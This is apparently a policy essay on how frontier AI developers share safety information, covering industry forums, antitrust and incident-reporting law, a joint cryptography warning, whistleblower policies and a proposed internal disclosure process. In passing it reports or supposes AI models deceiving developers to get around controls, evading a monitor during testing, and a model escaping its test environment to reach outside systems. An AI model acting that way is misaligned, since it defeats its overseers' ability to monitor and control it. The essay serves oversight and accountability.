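- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including better safeguards, safety tests and threat detection. A company that learns of a weakness in a rival's model may use that information to repair its own model, but not to advertise against the rival. The list makes it easier for lawyers to approve sharing because they know beforehand what the recipient may do with the information.

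The forum is not exempt from antitrust law, though people sometimes describe it as an exemption. Industry associations have no automatic immunity, and the engineers' society lost its case. The forum says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, which suggests that it, too, considers itself subject to the law. ProMarket has warned that another alliance, in which technology companies would share sensitive information to protect vital internet systems, risks violating Section 1. The forum's legal protection depends on what its members discuss and what they leave out.

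It is hard to tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. The forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that they have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of methods for getting past safeguards. It says this has supported their efforts to make their models safer, but doesn't say how many warnings they exchanged or give an example of a weakness that one company fixed because another reported it. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't see whether or how the forum would enforce it.

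The forum has a good reason not to publish the weaknesses themselves, but it could publish the number of warnings, how long members took to respond, and how many warnings led to a fix. Combined figures for all six companies wouldn't help an attacker or embarrass any one company.

The same comment suggested that legal and communications staff might be more willing to approve sharing research with other developers than with the public, because it creates less of a publicity problem. That seems plausible, and it would help companies share information that is too hazardous to publish. But it would be harmful if companies began using the forum instead of publishing research that is safe to make public. The agreement's three categories also don't obviously cover a company's conduct, so a member that skipped a promised safety test would have nothing to report unless the omission also revealed a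 weakness, a threat or a dangerous capability.

Rivals can also do more than the forum requires. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They did this without an antitrust exemption, which is good evidence that legal departments can approve such projects when someone senior wants them.

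### The law on sharing cyber threats

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to tell one another about attacks, partly because they feared lawsuits. The Act let them share cyber threat indicators, such as the address of a server that attackers use, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks that server.

Before sharing an indicator, a company had to remove personal information that it knew was not directly related to the threat. If it followed the rules, nobody could successfully sue it for sharing. Companies could exchange indicators for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law, though price fixing and dividing up markets remained illegal. A company that shared information with the government did not give up legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and the public couldn't obtain the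 information through a freedom of information request.

A description of a jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files might count as a threat indicator, because it shows how to defeat a security control. A test result showing that a model can help design a virus almost certainly wouldn't count. The Schiff–Banks bill would fill some of this gap. A software industry group said in a July release (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) that the bill would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and would build on the "proven foundation" of the 2015 Act.

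That description is a little generous. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The system doesn't count what companies send each other directly, so the Act may have been more useful than this suggests. But the figure shows that removing legal risk isn't enough to get people to share, since someone still has to do the work and they need to get something useful back.

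The Act was also temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. After that date, it protects companies that share threats only if Congress has renewed it again. Lawyers will probably be slow to approve urgent warnings if they first have to check whether the law is still in force, so any similar law for AI should be permanent or last for many years.

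### What companies must tell governments

Companies must obey reporting laws even if they decline to join voluntary agreements. Three laws require the largest AI developers to publish or hand over safety information. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble it, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU Act. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

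| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Safety documents | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every developer publishes a report with each new model | Large developers publish a safety framework | The EU's AI Office gets a framework and a report on each model, normally by the time of release |
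| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | The company may redact them but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can | Largely follows California | The code gives the AI Office the full version, and published summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information |

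California's redaction rule improves on the usual practice. A company may also redact material to protect public safety, its own cybersecurity or national security, but it has to keep the full text for five years. If it deletes a test result, it has to explain the deletion, and an investigator can later compare the explanation with the original. However, the law doesn't require anyone to make that comparison routinely. In Europe, the AI Office can read the full text from the start and must keep it confidential, but the public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

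How a law or code defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody has been hurt yet, the company might not have to report the theft. The EU code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with an initial report due within five days. The EU rule is better because a warning is most useful before the thieves do anything with the model.

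SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A safety researcher who finds this in the company's logs can now tell the legal department that failing to report it would break the law, which is a much stronger argument than the public interest.

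These reports go to the authorities, not the public. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. This encourages companies to be frank, but outside researchers learn about incidents late and without the developer's name.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would make voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. Sharing alone should not create that duty, but an incident that the law already covers should remain reportable even if the company first told other forum members about it. Otherwise a company could avoid having to report an incident by sharing it with competitors first.

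The maximum penalties differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could have to pay $600 million. A company lawyer deciding whether to report will take the EU fine much more seriously.

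Congress could still override the state laws. In late 2025, technology companies and the White House tried and failed to add an override to the defence bill, their second defeat that year (Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

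Whether this would reduce disclosure depends on what replaces the state duties. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A single federal duty could be better than two state ones if it covered stolen weights and had a short deadline. If a federal law cancelled the state duties without replacing them, American developers' main legal obligation to report incidents would be to Brussels, under the EU rules.

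### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, despite being competitors, warned in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

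| What the companies disclosed | What they kept back |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real and lie in the underlying mathematics | Which algorithms have them |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | The methods of attack |
| The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't have them | The exact dates of discovery |
| Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 | |

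This is a good example of publishing a conclusion while withholding the method. Someone who runs a bank's computer systems can act on the left-hand column by replacing the old cryptography sooner. Learning that there is something to find gives an attacker some help, but no instructions.

Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* gave details of an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and of another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing the methods endangered nobody and let other cryptographers study them. The company evidently did not apply one rule to all cryptography research.

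The December warning still went badly at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages. On Monday Anthropic announced a separate finding, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography that independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption, citing what AI companies had privately told the government, while another official statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement came three days later. If the companies and the government had released its four main points on Wednesday, they could probably have prevented much of the confusion without telling attackers anything more.

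None of the incident rules in California, New York or Europe clearly required the companies to report these weaknesses, because the models were unreleased and nobody is known to have been hurt. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the companies' cooperation to the accord they had signed at the White House in September. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but no duty to report such discoveries.

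An antitrust lawyer would find little to object to in the statement. It contains no prices or launch dates, and the companies found the weaknesses separately. In the most sensitive sentence, the companies say they are both strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Two rivals restricting their products at the same time could raise an antitrust question, but this restriction is narrow and each company has an obvious reason to adopt it independently.

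The weaknesses were in mathematics that other people had designed, and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. The case is therefore no evidence of how either company would handle an embarrassing fact, such as a serious failure in its own safeguards.

Withholding the dates is harder to assess than withholding the methods. An adversary might learn from exact dates which generation of models can make such discoveries. But without any dates, outsiders cannot check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could have said how many days passed between each discovery and the report to the government, which would have let the public judge the delay without revealing when it began.

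## Reporting a concern inside the company or to the authorities

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce the weaknesses in cryptography. If a company wants to keep a safety problem secret, outsiders may learn of it only from a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it.

Suppose an AI company has promised in its published safety framework not to give most staff access to a new model until it has tested whether the model can evade the company's monitoring. A safety researcher learns that managers gave 2,000 engineers access to a new model after only 60 of the 400 planned test runs. The model evaded the monitor in 9 of those 60. The researcher wants the company to withdraw access until the tests are complete.

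Few AI companies publish their rules for handling such a report. The most complete set is OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, issued in January (OpenAI, 2026), so we will assume that the invented company has the same rules.

### From a manager to the hotline

OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because judging them takes a lot of context. So the researcher starts with a manager, who decides whether to take the matter further. Managers are supposed to escalate concerns promptly, but the policy has no deadline. This manager may have approved the early access, and may also believe that 60 runs were enough. The researcher doesn't have to wait for an answer before going elsewhere.

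Employees can next turn to OpenAI's Integrity Line, a hotline that takes spoken and written reports, named or anonymous. OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who reports anonymously, and it can ask follow-up questions through the line. Anonymity protects someone in a large department much better than someone in a small team. If five people knew about the unfinished tests and one of them has just complained to a manager, others could guess who made the report even without the technical data.

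The compliance team runs the line and handles misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Investigators with no conflict of interest collect documents, interview the people involved and agree the outcome with the relevant manager. For an "AI Safety Concern", the team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

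The lighter process makes sense because researchers disagree about risk all the time, and few would speak freely in meetings if every disagreement could lead to interviews and a file. But the review can end without anyone considering whether the decision was good. If a vice-president with the authority to grant access knew about the 9 evasions and granted it anyway, the compliance team could close the case. The researcher is more likely to get a real investigation by reporting that managers knowingly broke a written promise, because OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct.

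### Investigators who also defend the company

Under OpenAI's earlier policy, staff could take a concern to a manager, HR, the legal department or the hotline (OpenAI, 2024). The compliance team now coordinates the process, but legal and HR staff still receive reports and help handle them.

A company lawyer's client is the company. If the researcher is right, the company has broken its own published promise and possibly the law, and the lawyers who look into the report may have to defend the company against the resulting claims. They want to know what happened, because they need the facts to defend the company well, but they also have reason to keep the findings out of writing and to claim privilege over the interviews. If the company later dismisses the researcher, it may withhold the records that show how managers reacted to the report. OpenAI's policy contains no assurance against this,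 according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

HR has a similar conflict of interest. It keeps the researcher's performance reviews, advises the managers the researcher has accused, and would handle a dismissal. OpenAI's HR department formally warned Aschenbrenner for sending a security memo to board members.

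Outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal is retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to her firing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove this was retaliation, and that other employees will notice that. OpenAI could hardly prove its own account either without making a personnel file public.

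Most whistleblowers report internally first anyway. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers at the SEC in 2021 had done so, as had 95 per cent of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Internal reporters would suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of the others (95 ÷ 75 compared with 5 ÷ 25) if both figures described the same population, but the first counts only people whose reports succeeded. Part of the difference is probably also because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about. But an employee who reports internally under their own name gives up that protection, so the warning still applies.

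The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if a legal department handles the reports. When the danger is urgent, following that advice could delay a fix, because someone inside the company could withdraw the 2,000 engineers' access in an afternoon, while a government agency might need months. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious, which would delay the researcher by days at most.

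### The board and the authorities

If the compliance team takes the concern seriously, it can pass it to senior leaders, to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The directors can overrule any manager, but under the policy the compliance team decides whether they hear about the concern. AIWI found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go straight to the committee.

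California's SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and to tell officers and directors about such reports every quarter. Neither duty appears in OpenAI's policy, though the company may carry them out anyway. Even with quarterly briefings, a report that arrives the day after a briefing could take three months to reach officers and directors, while the engineers keep using the model.

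The researcher may also go outside the company at any point. OpenAI tells staff that they can report to an authority without notifying the company. It names Congress, the SEC, the federal agencies for job discrimination and labour relations, and the California Attorney General, whose hotline accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. The officials who receive the report may decide not to act if nobody in the office can judge what 9 evasions in 60 runs means, or if the company has broken no law that the office enforces.

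A researcher who tells only the company can lose some legal protection. The Supreme Court has held that the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, don't cover people who never reported to the SEC. So if the company had also told investors that it finished all its tests, the researcher would be safer reporting that claim to the SEC as well.

OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) says confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The researcher could probably give the test results to the Attorney General but not to a journalist. Taking documents out of OpenAI's computer systems counts as theft unless the law protects it, so the researcher should ask a lawyer before copying the test log.

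### Getting companies to publish their rules

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports, and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of six major developers with a public policy, which it had released after the controversy over its exit agreements.

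One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer. Meta and Google's parent company didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why its policy was private, the company replied that it "only applies to xAI employees".

That December, Anthropic published a policy without a scandal or regulator forcing it to. A month later OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with the 13-page one. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the change could put pressure on other companies. By July 2026 Google, Meta and xAI still hadn't published a full policy.

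Anthropic's policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers only breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies that weren't public when AIWI reviewed it. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, and complaints about that officer go to the company's president. The researcher's report would therefore reach someone who understood the tests and had the power to act, but who was also responsible for the framework the company had broken.

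The most detailed comparison of whistleblowing policies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It looks at how much of each policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. It judges quality by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. An item gets zero if the institute found no information about it.

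The Future of Life Institute (2025) had scored all but one of the same companies the previous November.

| Company | What was public in July 2026 | Quality, Nov 2025 | Quality, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | Sections of its code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Harassment policy and code of conduct | 2.2 | 4.7 |
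| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | A passage in its code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No policy | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No policy | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No policy | 0 | 0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. Full marks on that item would raise its overall score to 5.6, level with Google. The overall score also weights the five groups of items equally, although they range from four to eight items each. A plain average of all 29 items gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 5.8 and 5.9.

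Some of the improvement since November came from companies disclosing more. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of five American companies that hadn't answered the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 and its score more than doubled, but that doesn't show that its employees were any safer. Google also earned much of its score through survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read. None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring whether its system works.

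Meta's record also shows that a written policy guarantees little. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director. An arbitrator's emergency ruling exposes her to a $50,000 penalty each time she disparages the company.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

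Many of these policies came after June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which companies have adopted only in part.

| What the letter asked companies to do | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Stop banning criticism about risks, or punishing it through people's vested pay | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped these bans from their standard exit terms. Meta still enforces one |
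| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic take anonymous reports, but company staff receive them first |
| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets | OpenAI encourages internal debate, but its policy offers little protection for public criticism |
| Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | OpenAI forbids this unless the law protects it |

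Companies adopted the first principle most fully, perhaps because the bans had become embarrassing and were easy to drop. The second would be fairly easy to adopt fully, since a hotline run by an outside firm could send each report to the compliance team, a director and an independent expert at the same time.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company can't know in advance what an employee will publish. To address this worry, the letter accepts that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once the company has one, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. The Future of Life Institute gave Google full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, but Google's staff would be taking a large risk if they relied on that score instead of the policy's wording.

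### Dangers that break no law

The letter also identified a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks it raised weren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a 2026 cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw to break out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

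Federal law has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but most private employees have no equivalent protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that California's general whistleblower law covers private employees only when they report a violation of law. Some states go further, including New York (Sayidali and colleagues) and Illinois (Bullock and Arnold).

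SB 53 now fills part of the gap in California, and the EU has its own rules. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than SB 53.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | AI company employees, plus contractors in a later version |
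| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem | The company or an authority, and in limited cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
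| What a court can do about retaliation | Order the company to stop and pay the employee's legal fees | Award compensation under national law | Reinstate the employee with double back pay |

Under SB 53, the employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees in cases like Beiermeister's, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal and the company holds most of the records.

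SB 53 would probably protect the researcher with the unfinished tests, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and this company didn't. If the company had never promised the tests, the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. The law defines that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a belief that a model would kill 20 people wouldn't qualify. SB 53 wouldn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who noticed the same problem, but California's general law would still protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken SB 53.

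Bullock and Arnold had warned against making protection depend on a company's own policies, since a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less. SB 53 avoids the most serious form of this problem because it also protects reports of catastrophic danger, regardless of the company's policies. But for smaller dangers, it protects more reports when a company's framework is detailed than when it is vague.

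The European rules cover far more people. They protect only reports about breaches of law, but ignoring a serious danger may be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's policy for EU staff also covers good-faith reports when it is unclear whether the law has been broken. The EU launched a secure online tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025.

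Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the committee responsible for the bill to act. As of June 2026, the bill was still in that committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, so the protections have a better chance of a vote. Neither version had become law by August. Congress could also reduce existing protection if the three-year override of state AI laws that Roll Call described covers SB 53's whistleblower rules.

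### Mistaken and hazardous reports

Executives worry that stronger protection would make their companies unmanageable and let staff give away trade secrets in the name of safety. Publishing a report could also do harm if the 9 evasions came from a bug in the monitor, or if the report described how the model avoided detection.

A confidential report to an authority avoids much of this harm, because officials can check it before anyone publishes it. Suppose a correct report prevents $5 million of harm on average. If a mistaken confidential report wastes $20,000 of staff time, confidential reports do more good than harm as long as about one in 250 is correct. If a mistaken public accusation costs the company $2 million, public accusations do more good than harm only if more than a quarter are correct. These figures are invented, but they show why the law can reasonably protect honest mistakes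 made to a regulator more readily than those made to the press. Neither OpenAI's policy nor the proposed federal law would protect someone who knowingly lied.

Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with set procedures for handling their reports. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks to competitors, and employees could expect someone qualified to read what they submit. Without such an office, a warning about a model's behaviour could go unaddressed because the official who receives it has never seen a test log and doesn't know whom to ask.

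Confidential reporting doesn't help if the authority ignores the warning. European law protects people who go public if they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. American law should contain a similar exception, limited to what the public needs to know. The researcher could then reveal that the company had skipped 340 of its 400 promised test runs, without explaining how the model evaded the monitor.

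## Designing a disclosure process and checking that it works

Most people who want to share safety information need someone with authority to approve a correction, a test result or a warning for another developer. They aren't whistleblowers, and few of them will need a hotline or a lawyer if the ordinary approval process works.

A company could build such a process from seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
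|---|---|---|
| Classify | The person asking fills in a one-page form | One working day |
| Release | Facts on a pre-approved list go out without further review | None |
| Decide | A named person with a duty to protect the public rules on everything else | 2 working days for urgent warnings, 10 for the rest |
| Explain | Every refusal comes with written reasons | With the decision |
| Escalate | An unanswered request moves up or goes out | At the deadline |
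| Appeal | A body outside the commercial chain can overturn a refusal | 10 working days |
| Log | The board sees the refusals | Every quarter |

These steps should replace the company's existing approvals for safety information, because adding them on top would only make researchers wait longer.

### Sorting the requests

The first three questions on the form are whether the document contains details that would help someone cause harm, a specific trade secret, or anything that a contract or privacy law protects. The fourth is whether the document would change an informed outsider's estimate of the danger. For the two-page note about a public test that gives inflated scores, the first three answers are no and the fourth is yes.

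If the legal department fills in the form, researchers will wait for a classification just as they used to wait for approval. But if nobody checks how researchers classify their own work, one of them will eventually tick "no" for a prompt that works as an attack. A reasonable compromise is to let the researcher classify the document and give a colleague trained in spotting hazards until the end of the day to object. Many documents will need to be split so the safe part can proceed.

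The list of pre-approved disclosures might include whether and when the company ran a promised test, and corrections to its own published statements. General permission to share anything harmless would cover more, but nervous employees wouldn't rely on it because they would have to guess what a manager might later call harmful.

After an embarrassing disclosure, managers may quietly shorten the list of information cleared for release, so removing an item should require the board's approval. Facts that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret together. For example, if a company kept denying guesses about a model's size, the denials would narrow down the answer. Someone should review the list every quarter alongside everything released under it.

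### Deciding and explaining

Companies often require several departments to approve the release of safety information, which can block most requests even if each department usually says yes. Giving the decision to one person, who hears the same objections but can overrule them, avoids this problem.

Unlike a communications reviewer's job description, the decision-maker's should include a duty to people outside the company. The annual appraisal should count harmful refusals as well as harmful releases, because someone blamed only for releases has a reason to refuse. The decision-maker can't waive a contract or a privacy law, but a lawyer who cites one as grounds for withholding information should have to say which one.

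Letting one person decide on disclosures has its own risks. That person may be ill, overworked or friendly with the managers whom a finding would embarrass. A deputy can cover absences and take any case that concerns the decision-maker's own work.

A useful refusal identifies the passage, the harm and the date when someone will look at it again:

> We are withholding paragraph 3 because it contains a prompt that still gets past two companies' filters. We approve the rest for release today. We will reconsider paragraph 3 when both companies have fixed their filters, or on 1 March if they haven't.

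A phone call would be quicker and probably franker, but the researcher would have no written record to show an appeal body. Lawyers can keep their advice in a separate memo.

AI companies could usefully adapt a rule from software security. Project Zero, a Google team that finds security flaws in its own and other companies' products, publishes a flaw if the product's maker says it won't fix it. The team then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug, which people can normally discuss in public (Google Project Zero, 2019). This gives makers a reason to assess reports properly. Under an AI company's version, a reviewer who said a finding was too trivial to count as a safety problem couldn't also withhold it as too dangerous to share.

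### When the deadline passes

For over a decade, Google's security researchers let software makers decide when to disclose a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero team then began giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the details if they hadn't.

According to its own figures, Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025 that makers had either fixed or left unfixed at the deadline. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, so they met the extended deadline 96.9 per cent of the time. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Of the 298 flaws that makers did not fix within 90 days, they fixed 80 per cent in the next two weeks, which suggests that they timed their work to the deadline. One company's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven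 years.

These results are encouraging, but Project Zero had no comparable group of flaws without a deadline. It also acknowledges that some makers dealt with its reports at the expense of reports without one, so part of the improvement may have come from makers changing which reports they handled first. An AI company that set a deadline for reviewing papers but not for reviewing warnings to other developers could expect its reviewers to neglect the warnings.

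The bigger difference is that Project Zero already holds the information and can publish it without the maker's consent, which a researcher at an AI company can't do. An internal deadline therefore works only if the company has decided beforehand what happens when nobody answers.

| If nobody answers | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The request fails | Nothing hazardous gets out by accident | A reviewer can refuse by doing nothing |
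| The request succeeds | Reviewers have a strong reason to answer | An attack method could go out because someone was on holiday |
| The request goes to someone senior | A person still checks it | The senior person may sit on it too |

Silence should count as approval only when the colleague who checked the form has confirmed that the document contains nothing hazardous, secret or legally protected. Any other document that gets no reply should go to a senior person for three days and then automatically to the appeal body. The person who wrote the note about inflated scores could publish it on the eleventh working day.

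Urgent cases need a shorter limit. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the 90-day limit fell to seven days if attackers were already using a flaw. The equivalent urgent case for an AI company is a warning about a weakness that someone is already exploiting.

Deadlines can cause mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month interval had ended, and said the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). This is the company's own explanation for being late, but it is plausible. Similarly, a reviewer with an hour left may approve a paper without reading the appendix, or reject it as a precaution.

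Software makers raised similar worries when Project Zero decided to shorten its deadline. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the deadline would fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, because AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. Makers had warned that a sudden change could lead them to fix minor flaws that had a deadline before serious flaws that had none, and that some might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages. An AI company could likewise start with a limit of 20 working days and move to 10 once its reviewers meet the first limit.

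A complicated paper may still need longer, so the decision-maker should be able to extend the deadline once and record the reason in the log. Extensions should be rare, because frequent ones would make the deadlines meaningless. Project Zero extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases and published a list of them, which included the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors.

### Who has the final say

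A company's safety officer is a good choice to make the first decision about disclosure, since they understand the findings and can respond within days. But safety officers usually report to the chief executive, so someone else should hear appeals.

| Who hears appeals | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can overrule every department at once | Answers for revenue and reputation, and has little time |
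| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and learns most of what it knows from managers |
| Outside trustees | Have less to gain from silence | Need technical help, and the company's owners may be able to overrule them |

Anthropic has a body of this last kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to keep the company to its public mission. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust picks four of the company's seven directors and can stop company decisions. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

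The Trust's documented powers over disclosure concern Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for publishing these reports with some redactions, such as details of training methods. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewer, and the company must brief the Trust regularly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the third version of the policy, as released in February, also required the board and the Trust to approve reports in which the company justified going ahead partly by how little its model added to existing risk.

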